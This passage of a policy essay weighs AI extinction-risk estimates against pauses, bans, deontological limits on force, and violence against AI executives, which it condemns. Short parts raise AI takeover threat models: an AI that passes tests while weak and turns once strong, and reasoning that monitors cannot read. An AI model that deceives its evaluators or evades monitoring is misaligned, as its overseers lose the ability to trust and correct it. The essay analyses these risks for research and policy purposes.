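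Their paper describes a more limited policy that lets low-risk industries adopt the technology freely but bars the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date. When companies ignore part of the harm they might cause, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation. MacAskill similarly suggests that governments could ban certain kinds of AI, such as systems trained to carry out long tasks, without banning all progress.

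### False alarms and missed warnings

Lukas Gloor's *AI pause can be the best course of action* defends a five-year pause even at a 5% risk. Gloor adds that critics should judge the best pause governments could realistically adopt, not one that ignores side effects. That pause may turn out to be conditional, so his argument is compatible with MacAskill's view.

A commenter replied that pushing for a pause too early could discredit the idea. In 2024, before GPT-5 existed, the commenter imagined a huge campaign to stop its release. The campaign fails, nothing terrible happens, and the same thing happens with the next two models. When a dangerous system arrives, people no longer take calls for a pause seriously. Gloor agreed that timing mattered.

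Lost credibility could matter a great deal. In the worked example, waiting for the test is better than pausing now only if governments act on at least 65% of its warnings. But a conditional pause can lose credibility too, since nearly a third of the warnings in the example are false alarms.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in a reply to MacAskill, doubts that tests on weaker systems would reveal the danger. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army will still eventually be large enough for a coup, and the general's loyalty while he was weak is little evidence of what he will do then. An AI too weak to take over might likewise pass tests that would be no guide to how a stronger one would behave. If Bensinger is right, the 90% detection rate in the example is much too high.

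MacAskill expects people to get through this period in small steps, with each generation of AI helping them align or control the next. Even with smaller jumps between systems, people would still have to know that the AI helping them was trustworthy.

They also disagree about how much political feasibility should count. Bensinger thinks dismissing a ban because nobody will adopt it can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He suggests that people state the conditions under which they would support one, so that others can judge whether those conditions hold. MacAskill thinks promoting the book's view can do harm even if no ban follows. He once tried to interest someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, but the person thought AI safety meant stopping AI and dismissed it as a dumb idea. This is only one case, and MacAskill was guessing that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big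 factor.

### The estimate and the measures

Bensinger first took MacAskill to be telling governments to let the companies race. MacAskill said this was a misreading and that he wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down. After a discussion with Shlegeris, Bensinger thought the two sides probably agreed about most of what mattered for policy, including monitoring of computing power. He thought this agreement mattered far more than whether the risk was 20% to 50% or higher.

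That is reasonable for monitoring, which could be worthwhile across the whole range, but not for a ban imposed by force. In the earlier comparison, someone who puts the baseline risk at 5% should reject the ban even if there is no milder alternative. At 40%, the ban is better than doing nothing, but whether it is better than the milder package depends on whether that package removes more than 11.5% of the risk.

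The estimates also depend on what people expect milder measures to achieve. MacAskill says he knows nobody who puts the risk at 10% and also thinks that only a global halt could reduce it. People who expect milder measures to fail will usually give a higher figure. The 2.6% estimate, for example, includes a 70% chance that researchers find better alignment methods if ordinary training fails, and a 60% chance that people shut AI down after a near miss if those methods fail too. Without those two safeguards, the blogger's other numbers give a risk of 21.6%.

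## The view that some measures are wrong however high the risk

Every comparison so far has judged a measure by its good and bad effects. Many people also care how a measure achieves those effects, and think some measures would be wrong even if the good outweighed the bad. The usual example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs could save them. Killing the healthy patient would save four lives on balance, yet people universally condemn it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007).

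A moral constraint, such as a rule against killing innocent people, forbids an act even when the act would prevent more acts of the same kind. Someone who accepts this rule may not kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing two. Philosophers call theories with such constraints deontological, and they disagree about whether violating a constraint is ever permissible.

### Absolute constraints and thresholds

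Absolutists think some measures are wrong however much risk they would avert. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which could apply literally when the risk is extinction. Threshold deontologists think a moral constraint holds only until the harm from respecting it becomes great enough. They might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand.

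Suppose a government could cut the AI risk by a tenth by imprisoning 1,000 researchers who have broken no law. Under the expected-value rule, the measure is worth taking if the risk is above one in 800,000, even if each imprisonment counts as a death. An absolutist would refuse however high the risk. A threshold deontologist might refuse unless the imprisonment prevents at least 100 million expected deaths (a figure invented for illustration).

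| Baseline risk | Expected deaths prevented | Expected-value rule | Threshold of 100 million | Absolute constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | Imprison | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10% | 80 million | Imprison | Refuse | Refuse |
| 15% | 120 million | Imprison | Imprison | Refuse |
| 50% | 400 million | Imprison | Imprison | Refuse |

For a threshold deontologist, the size of the risk matters only once it reaches a certain level. If the threshold is 12.5%, a rise from 1% to 12% makes no difference. At 12.5% the constraint no longer rules the measure out, and whether it is justified depends on its consequences, though philosophers disagree about whether the wrong should still carry extra weight. On a sliding-scale version, the threshold depends on how serious the wrong is, so it would take a smaller risk to justify a week's detention than a life sentence.

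Nobody has a good account of where the threshold should be, or of why it should be 100 million rather than 90 million or 200 million. A threshold also seems to have the strange result that, if a killing would save one person too few to be permissible, someone could make it permissible by endangering one more person whom it would also save. These are real problems, but the alternatives to a threshold are to imprison innocent people over a one-in-800,000 risk or to let everyone die to avoid imprisoning them.

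### A small chance of an enormous loss

The table counts expected deaths, so it treats a 12.5% chance of losing 8 billion people like the certain loss of a billion. One reason to count this way is that if a constraint may be broken when doing so would certainly save a thousand people, it would be odd to forbid breaking it for a 99% chance of saving everyone. Because governments are never certain about the future, a constraint that could be broken only when the result was certain would in practice be absolute.

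But counting expected deaths can mean that the constraint rules out almost nothing, especially if future generations count. Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, calculates that on standard utilitarianism, raising the probability of human survival by a millionth of a percentage point is equivalent to saving about a billion lives. A reduction in risk a tenth that size would then meet a threshold of 100 million deaths. People could claim so small an effect for almost any measure, and nobody could check the claim.

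Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* argues that deontologists should not simply multiply probabilities by values, because people who don't know whether an act is in their power face a different choice from people who do. A government that knew imprisoning people would save humanity could choose to save humanity, but if it saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance, it could only choose to imprison people in the hope of saving humanity, which may be much harder to justify.

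Another approach still multiplies probabilities by values but caps the value of saving lives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. Saving lives then never justifies an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough people for certain could justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. If the rescue is uncertain, the limit shrinks in proportion. A measure that cut AI risk by one percentage point could carry at most a 0.1% chance of killing one innocent person, and counting trillions of future people among those saved would not raise that limit.

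Near the cap, saving 8 billion people counts for hardly more than saving 1 billion, which is hard to accept when the question is how much extinction matters. Still, some limit of this kind seems necessary if a constraint is to rule anything out when the stakes are this large.

### Measures that might kill innocent people

Few proposed measures would certainly kill an innocent person, but most would carry some chance of it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three ways to apply an absolute constraint to risky acts and finds fault with all of them. Forbidding every act that might break the constraint would rule out nearly everything, including criminal trials, while forbidding only acts certain to break it would rule out almost nothing. The third option is to set a limit on the acceptable probability, but several acts can each fall below the limit and together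 exceed it.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrate the trouble with two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop the skiers only by shooting them, and may shoot deliberate killers but not people who are unaware of the danger. Suppose shooting is allowed only if the chance of hitting an unaware person is at most 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being unaware. The marksman may then shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is unaware is 7.8%. Enforcing a ban on AI for decades would raise the same difficulty, since twenty confrontations that each carried a 1% chance of war would together carry an 18% chance.

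Some philosophers would apply the limit to each person's risk instead of the total. Huemer objects that this favours spreading danger widely. A limit of 0.1% per person would allow a policy that exposed all 8 billion people to a 0.09% risk of death, causing 7.2 million expected deaths, but would forbid one that exposed a single person to a 0.2% risk. Lazar's *In dubious battle* also rejects a fixed standard of proof for killing, like the one criminal courts use.

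A limit of this kind would also count against building AI. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% thinks that AI developers are together exposing everyone to a hundred times the 0.1% limit, mostly without consent. Häggström makes a similar complaint about consent. So a person who rejects forceful measures because they endanger innocent people can't assume that letting development continue avoids endangering them.

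Many deontologists also distinguish harm that people intend from harm they only foresee. Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot may bomb a military target knowing that some civilians will die, if the target is important enough, but may not aim at the civilians. A state that struck an illegal data centre would intend to destroy the chips, and any nuclear retaliation would be another government's act. Someone who set out to kill researchers could use neither defence. These distinctions don't change anyone's chance of surviving a war that followed the strike, and critics think they have no moral importance.

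### Singer's and Torres's warning

Peter Singer is a utilitarian, so he can't object that drastic measures violate moral constraints. He worries instead about what people do once they believe that one outcome matters more than everything else. In *The Hinge of History*, a column, Singer (2021) warned that seeing present problems through the lens of extinction can shrink them "to almost nothing" while justifying almost anything that makes survival more likely (also published in Common Dreams, 2021, and The Kathmandu Post, 2021). He credits the point to Émile Torres, a philosopher who has become a prominent critic of longtermism.

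Singer points out that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis used the goal of a thousand-year Reich in the same way. He does not suggest that anyone now writing about extinction would accept atrocities, but he adds that Marx never imagined a regime would terrorise its people in his name.

*AI doomers built a radical ideology*, published in 2026 by the opinion newsletter Dossier, makes a similar charge. It argues that even a modest probability of extinction leads a consistent utilitarian to alarming conclusions, and asks when patience with democratic institutions becomes a moral failure.

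In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) mocks the idea that AI can't be an extinction risk because believing it is one might lead someone to violence. He is right that a belief can be both dangerous and true. But this doesn't answer Singer, who didn't deny that extinction was possible. A better reply is that people can think extinction would be uniquely terrible and still accept limits on how to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley, for instance, want governments to stay within what citizens would support. The weakness of this reply is that a limit that can be overridden to save enough expected lives may not last long once trillions of future people are counted.

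Singer's remedy is to prefer measures that also help people living now, such as reducing poverty and improving education. He thinks these are as likely as almost anything else to make things better. That is hard to believe for AI, since schools would probably do much less than alignment research to prevent a takeover. But his broader advice is sound, because the case for a measure that would be worth taking anyway depends less on whether the estimate of extinction risk is right.

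### Private violence

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Gunfire hit the house within three days, and authorities said hatred of AI had motivated the first attack, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (OPB, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder over the firebombing. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that violent threats against AI companies were rising by July.

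Groups that campaign against AI risk condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate protest group, said the suspect had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over about two years. None openly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as ambiguous.

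An earlier warning came in 2025, when a former leader of Stop AI disappeared after suggesting that he might turn to violence against OpenAI, although the group had rejected violence from the start. *You can't trust violence*, a post written just after the attack on Altman's home, says its author had phoned AI companies to alert their security teams.

Yudkowsky wants states to use force if necessary, and critics have asked why individuals shouldn't do the same. He answers that lawful force comes from a few known sources and follows rules people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. They can't avoid private violence that way. He also thinks private violence couldn't stop AI, though a treaty might, because only a rule that applies everywhere could work. If someone stopped one company, others would buy the chips instead, and if one researcher left, another would make a different advance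 a few months later.

He therefore thinks a very high p(doom) gives no reason for violence. He compares such violence to a parent killing puppies because a child has cancer. It doesn't matter whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. In terms of the expected-value rule, he thinks violence reduces the risk by about zero, so there is no break-even risk.

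An attack might slow AI down, but Yudkowsky thinks that shutting down 5% of research would only mean that everyone died slightly later. An attack could also increase the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk without an attack at 99%, and the remaining 1% is entirely the chance that governments agree on a ban. An attack that made agreement a tenth less likely would raise the risk to 99.1%.

Other safety advocates worry mainly about this loss of trust. *You can't trust violence* argues that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and make international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, written before the attack on Altman's home, adds that AI companies' employees would probably unite and treat safety advocates as enemies, and that news coverage would shift from the danger of AI to crime.

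The evidence that violence fails is good but indirect. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but they studied campaigns for independence or regime change, and *You can't trust violence* acknowledges that a campaign to stop a technology may differ. The post also suggests that movements usually turn violent because of repression, not ideology. It acknowledges exceptions, including people who bombed abortion clinics because they believed they were preventing murder, an example that gives Singer some support.

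All these arguments depend on violence being ineffective, but a moral constraint would still apply if violence worked. In its statement, PauseAI appeals to principle as well as strategy. Advocates have good reason to give both kinds of argument, since a young person who is desperate enough may doubt the strategic one.

Working institutions also help prevent violence. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* argues that people are much less likely to turn to violence if they think votes and laws can restrain AI companies. Altman asked people to work within the democratic process, but Platformer notes that OpenAI has fought attempts to regulate it. The Combating Terrorism Center similarly finds that past violence against new technologies tended to occur when people saw concentrated harm, no official way to seek redress, and obvious targets.

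### Why the person who acts is often mistaken

Even people who care only about the common good can do harm when each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each take the same step without anyone's permission. Each estimates its value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, most will hold back, but it takes only one overestimate for it to happen. With *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making that mistake,

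*chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

The table uses their assumption that errors are independent and follow a bell curve. It gives the harm in standard deviations, so a harm of 1 is about the size of a typical error.

| People able to act | Harm of 1 | Harm of 2 | Harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% | 13% |
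| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 74% |

If the harm is 3, a person has to overestimate the step's value by three standard deviations before acting. About one person in 740 will do that, so among a thousand people, someone probably will. Far more than a thousand people have heard that AI might kill everyone, so a person who concludes that only violence can prevent this should suspect that the conclusion comes from an unusually large error. The errors won't be fully independent, because many of these people read the same essays. That makes a lone mistake less likely than the table shows, but it also makes agreement among friends weak evidence.

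Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act. In one version of their model, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if it is above 1. Simpler options are to follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly paused work on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines.

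One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action usually helps. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Either way, killing differs from leaking because it cannot be undone, whereas the public can examine a leaked document and reject it.

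The unilateralist's curse also applies to companies and governments. If several companies could build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first. Under the draft treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, any member could attack a suspected project on its own initiative, so the government that most overestimated the threat might be the one that decides.

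## How far an intervention would lower the risk

Because p(doom) includes a guess about future precautions, it can obscure how much a particular measure would lower the risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), estimates the risk of an AI takeover at five levels of effort. Charbel Raphael, who criticised parts of the scheme, made a table that lists these risks beside the probability of each level of effort.

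| Course taken | Chance of this course | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| International slowdown of about ten years | 5% | 7% |
| US government secures one to three years for safety work | 10% | 13% |
| Leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| Small team inside a company works on safety with little support | 45% | 45% |
| Almost no effort | 15% | 75% |

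The average risk, weighted by the chance of each course, is 38%, but that is the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to campaign for the ten-year slowdown. Their baseline is the average of the other four rows, about 40%. If the slowdown would leave a risk of 7%, it would lower the risk by about 33 percentage points. Another person with the same p(doom) of 38% might expect the slowdown to leave a risk of 36%, and could reasonably ignore the campaign.

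Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) partly for this reason. In a 2025 thread, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that people need a probability of doom conditional on action, and that two people with the same number may have very different models of the problem. He would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction.

Forum readers found problems with that question too. Some asked whose policy he meant, and one pointed out that the question needs a target risk, such as 10% or 1%, because every policy leaves some chance of extinction. Another preferred to estimate the probability of a bad outcome given a particular strategy and particular facts about how hard alignment is, which is closer to what the expected-value rule requires.

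*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) argues that a high risk of catastrophe doesn't justify an intervention that almost certainly won't prevent it. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Critics sometimes say that working on AI safety is like handing over the wallet, and its defenders reply that p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is too high for the comparison to hold. In the paper's example, God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and the stranger offers to rig the toss for heaven in return for the wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay the stranger, because he has practically no chance of changing the result.

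Thornley nevertheless thinks one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on. Small reductions can also add up. If 10,000 people each lowered the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, together they would lower it by one point. One reader argued that the defenders' reply works better for governments than for individuals, because a government facing a large risk usually has some power to reduce it.

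### Shares of the risk and odds of survival

The ban in the earlier examples removed a fifth of the AI risk at every baseline, so its benefit rose in proportion to the baseline. Other measures may improve the odds of survival by a fixed factor instead. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. At a baseline risk of 50% they are 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.5 makes them 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance of survival. In general,

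*remaining risk = p ÷ (p + k × (1 − p))*

where *p* is the baseline risk and *k* is the factor. The table compares a measure that removes a third of the risk with one that multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Baseline risk | Reduction if a third of the risk goes | Reduction if the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33 points | 0.33 points |
| 10% | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 16.7 points | 10 points |
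| 90% | 30 points | 4.3 points |
| 99% | 33 points | 0.49 points |

At baseline risks of 10% or less, the two patterns give nearly the same answer, but at 99% they differ by a factor of 67. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain therefore has to say which pattern applies.

If a measure multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by a fixed factor, there can also be a baseline risk above which it is not worth taking. Suppose a measure's downsides are as bad as one percentage point of risk, whatever happens afterwards. If it multiplies the odds by 1.5, it is worth taking when the baseline risk is between about 3% and 98%. Above that range, it lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, which is too little to make up for its downsides.

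Alignment research seems to fit the odds pattern, in which an intervention multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Extra research changes the outcome only if the problem is slightly too hard for the work that people would have done anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 1% thinks existing efforts will almost certainly be enough, and someone who puts it at 99% thinks they will almost certainly fall far short. In both cases, another year of research will seldom make the difference. Yudkowsky measures progress in a similar way. He said his "death with dignity" essay was about improving humanity's log-odds, and adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

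A ban could lower the risk from superintelligence by the same proportion however hard alignment turned out to be. If it had a one-in-five chance of holding permanently, for example, it would remove a fifth of the risk. But if the ban only gave researchers more time, its benefit would depend on whether they were close to solving alignment.

This affects the argument for risking war. A ban that raises the chance of survival from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5. If the baseline risk is 99%, the same factor raises the chance of survival from 1% to only 1.49%, rather than to the 20.8% in the earlier calculation. The highest acceptable chance of a war that kills half of all people then falls from 100% to about 66%. The argument still justifies accepting a very high chance of such a war, but no longer a certain one.

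### The likeliest route to survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If they don't, governments might ban it. If the ban fails, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy people. Failing that, people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, which the paper calls oversight. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so p(doom) is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed.

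This gives the fixed-share pattern, since halving any one chance of failure halves the total risk. It also shows how two people with the same p(doom) can need different measures. In the next table, the first column uses the paper's figures for someone most hopeful about alignment, and the second uses invented figures for someone most hopeful about a ban.

| | Hopeful about alignment | Hopeful about a ban |
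|---|---|---|
| Chance that science stalls | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a lasting ban | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that alignment works | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that oversight works | 40% | 40% |
| **p(doom)** | **21.6%** | **21.6%** |
| p(doom) if alignment becomes 10 points likelier to work | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| p(doom) if a ban becomes 10 points likelier | 18.9% | 17.3% |
| p(doom) if alignment gains 10 points and a ban loses 10 | 19.4% | 22.7% |

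Each person gains most from strengthening the route they already consider most likely. The measure in the last row helps on one person's estimates but does harm on the other's.

Cappelen and colleagues give a reason such a trade-off might occur. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a stronger system that can evade the technique destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest preparing to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban, rather than letting such disasters happen.

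It is hard to know how often an accident would lead people to stop or restrict a dangerous technology. The paper mentions the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, but also road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year without leading to a ban on cars. A policy that relied on accidents would also work only if the first serious one were small enough to survive.

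### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

In an online exchange about pausing, one participant guessed that a one-year pause around the time someone builds AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause, and thought it would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. The other participant doubted that any measure could improve the chance that much, because their p(doom) was not much above 10%.

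They then calculated how much a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction to save more lives than it loses. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's population died each year. If AI arriving on time would have saved all of those people, the pause would have to lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. This calculation counts only people now alive.

If the baseline risk is 50%, the pause would have to remove a little over 1% of it. At 10% the pause would have to remove 7% of the risk, and at 1%, 70%. The post *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* gives a p(doom) of 2.76% for the next 15 years, which would require the pause to remove a quarter of the risk. If the baseline is below 0.7%, even a pause that removed all the risk would fail the test.

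The requirement is probably too strict, because superintelligence would not immediately cure everyone who was about to die. If it saved a quarter of them, the pause would need to lower the risk by less than 0.2 percentage points. People who die during a pause also lose nothing if the AI would have killed them anyway, a possibility Bostrom's delay models include. If the baseline risk is 50%, this alone halves the requirement.

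Another participant objected that the calculation should start from the risk if someone builds AGI, not from overall p(doom), which includes the possibility that nobody does. Suppose overall p(doom) is 10% and the chance that someone builds AGI is 50%. The risk is then 20% once AGI is about to arrive, and a pause at that point needs to remove only 3.5% of that risk.

The person with the lower estimate thought a pause could plausibly lower the risk enough, but was sceptical of the explanations people had given for how it would help. This doubt matters more than exactly how much a pause would need to lower the risk, because a year's pause would lead to as many deaths if researchers learned nothing useful as it would if they solved alignment.

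### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

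Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used its own model to estimate how long the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

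Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks may be a serious commercial sacrifice and still make almost no difference to when AI becomes dangerous. If safety research were cutting a 10% risk by a tenth each year, two or three extra days of research would lower it by less than 0.01 percentage points. This counts only the time gained, though. Six weeks of work on security might also prevent a theft, and better alignment methods might make the new model safer, regardless of when dangerous capabilities arrive. Nobody has published an estimate of those benefits in percentage points of risk.

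Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, provided that the company keeps doing it while AI takes over AI research. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

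In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's idea of a slowdown to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. After reading the details, he raised the speed after braking from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour.

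Amodei has also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

A real halt would also have to cover research inside the companies. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including ones that companies use only internally. The government might enforce this by making companies devote all their computing power to serving customers.

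### Longer slowdowns

Limiting the supply of computing power could have a larger effect than postponing one training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length, so progress that would have taken four years takes eight. The paper finds some support for its theory in two AI model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where task length rises with training computation as predicted. But that comparison can't test what would happen if governments restricted computing power for years.

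How much a slowdown lowers the risk depends on how well people run it, as well as how long it lasts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed Plan A, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the proposal's writers, estimates the probability of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. On these estimates, running the slowdown well instead of crudely adds 45 percentage points, more than the 30 points that a crude slowdown adds over none.

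A well-run slowdown would let developers make AI systems more capable while keeping them safe to use, and have those systems work on alignment. It would also let countries agree to avoid efficient but dangerous designs. For example, companies can currently monitor some AI systems by reading the reasoning they write out in words, but a new design might work better by reasoning in a form that people can't read. Under a verified agreement, countries could ban that design and use extra computing power to make up for the lost efficiency.

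The 95% figure applies only if everything goes to plan. The same post cites an estimate of about a 50% chance that an international deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If a breakdown left the world with the same 20% chance of a great future as it would have had without a slowdown, the overall chance would be 57.5%. If it left only a 10% chance, the overall chance would be 52.5%. Both are far better than 20%, but the gain is about half what it would be if everything went to plan. These probabilities are also the judgements of someone who helped write the plan, and they are for a great future, while a future that falls short of that need not be a catastrophe.

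Greenblatt's estimates suggest that less drastic measures bring much of the benefit. The estimated risk is 45% with a small, poorly supported team, 20% with a company that spends months of its lead on safety, and 7% with a ten-year international slowdown. But some of the drop from 45% to 20% may come from having more careful people in charge, so a few months' pause imposed on a reluctant company might achieve much less.

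Charbel Raphael objects that if the United States slows down alone, it can't spend three years on safety work if Chinese companies catch up in one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an international agreement. A slowdown of a few months could still be worthwhile for someone who would settle for a smaller reduction in risk.

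### How a pause could backfire

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Other critics worry that if chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, companies might make several years of progress in a few months once it ends, with less time to notice problems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the likely effect somewhere between two extremes. Either AI catches up to where it would have been and the pause causes no lasting delay, or progress resumes at its old rate and a one-year pause delays everything by a year.

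Supporters answer that a pause need not lead to a stockpile of chips, because the same agreement could limit their production. Plan A does allow more data centres, but the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada. Neither country could easily defend its data centres against the other, so each would destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. This is a clever answer to the overhang, but it would be extremely hard to negotiate.

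A pause may also come at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can know in advance when safety work will be most useful, and that a pause that ends before that period might not lengthen it and could even shorten it. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo, it recommends adjustable limits, such as a cap on computing power that rises over time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that an early pause can waste political support and a country's lead over its rivals. It still says a crude slowdown is probably better than nothing.

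Some critics say a partly successful ban would be the worst outcome, because careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. Supporters reply that this describes a failed pause rather than a real one. That is a fair point about definitions, but anyone deciding whether to support a pause has to account for the chance that it fails.

Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. A pause that works would cut it to 5%, and one that backfires would raise it to 13%. The pause lowers the expected risk if its chance of working is above 37.5%. Now suppose the baseline is 95% and the two outcomes change the odds of survival by the same factors. A pause that works would cut the risk to 90%, and one that backfires would raise it to about 96.2%. The pause would then lower the expected risk if its chance of working were above about 20%.

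## How much danger the interventions themselves bring

A pause enforced with threats can also fail by starting a war. Earlier examples assumed hypothetical wars that killed 2 billion people or half of humanity. Published estimates of deaths in a war between real nuclear powers go that high, mainly because of hunger.

### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Cities burning in a nuclear war would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, modelled how six wars producing between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot would affect crops, fisheries and livestock. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United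 States and Russia. Fewer than 500 million people live in the United States and Russia, so most of the 5 billion would die in other countries.

Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, estimates that the explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. The collapse of farming might kill ten times as many as the explosions. His estimates appear in the announcement of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), a talk at Stanford University.

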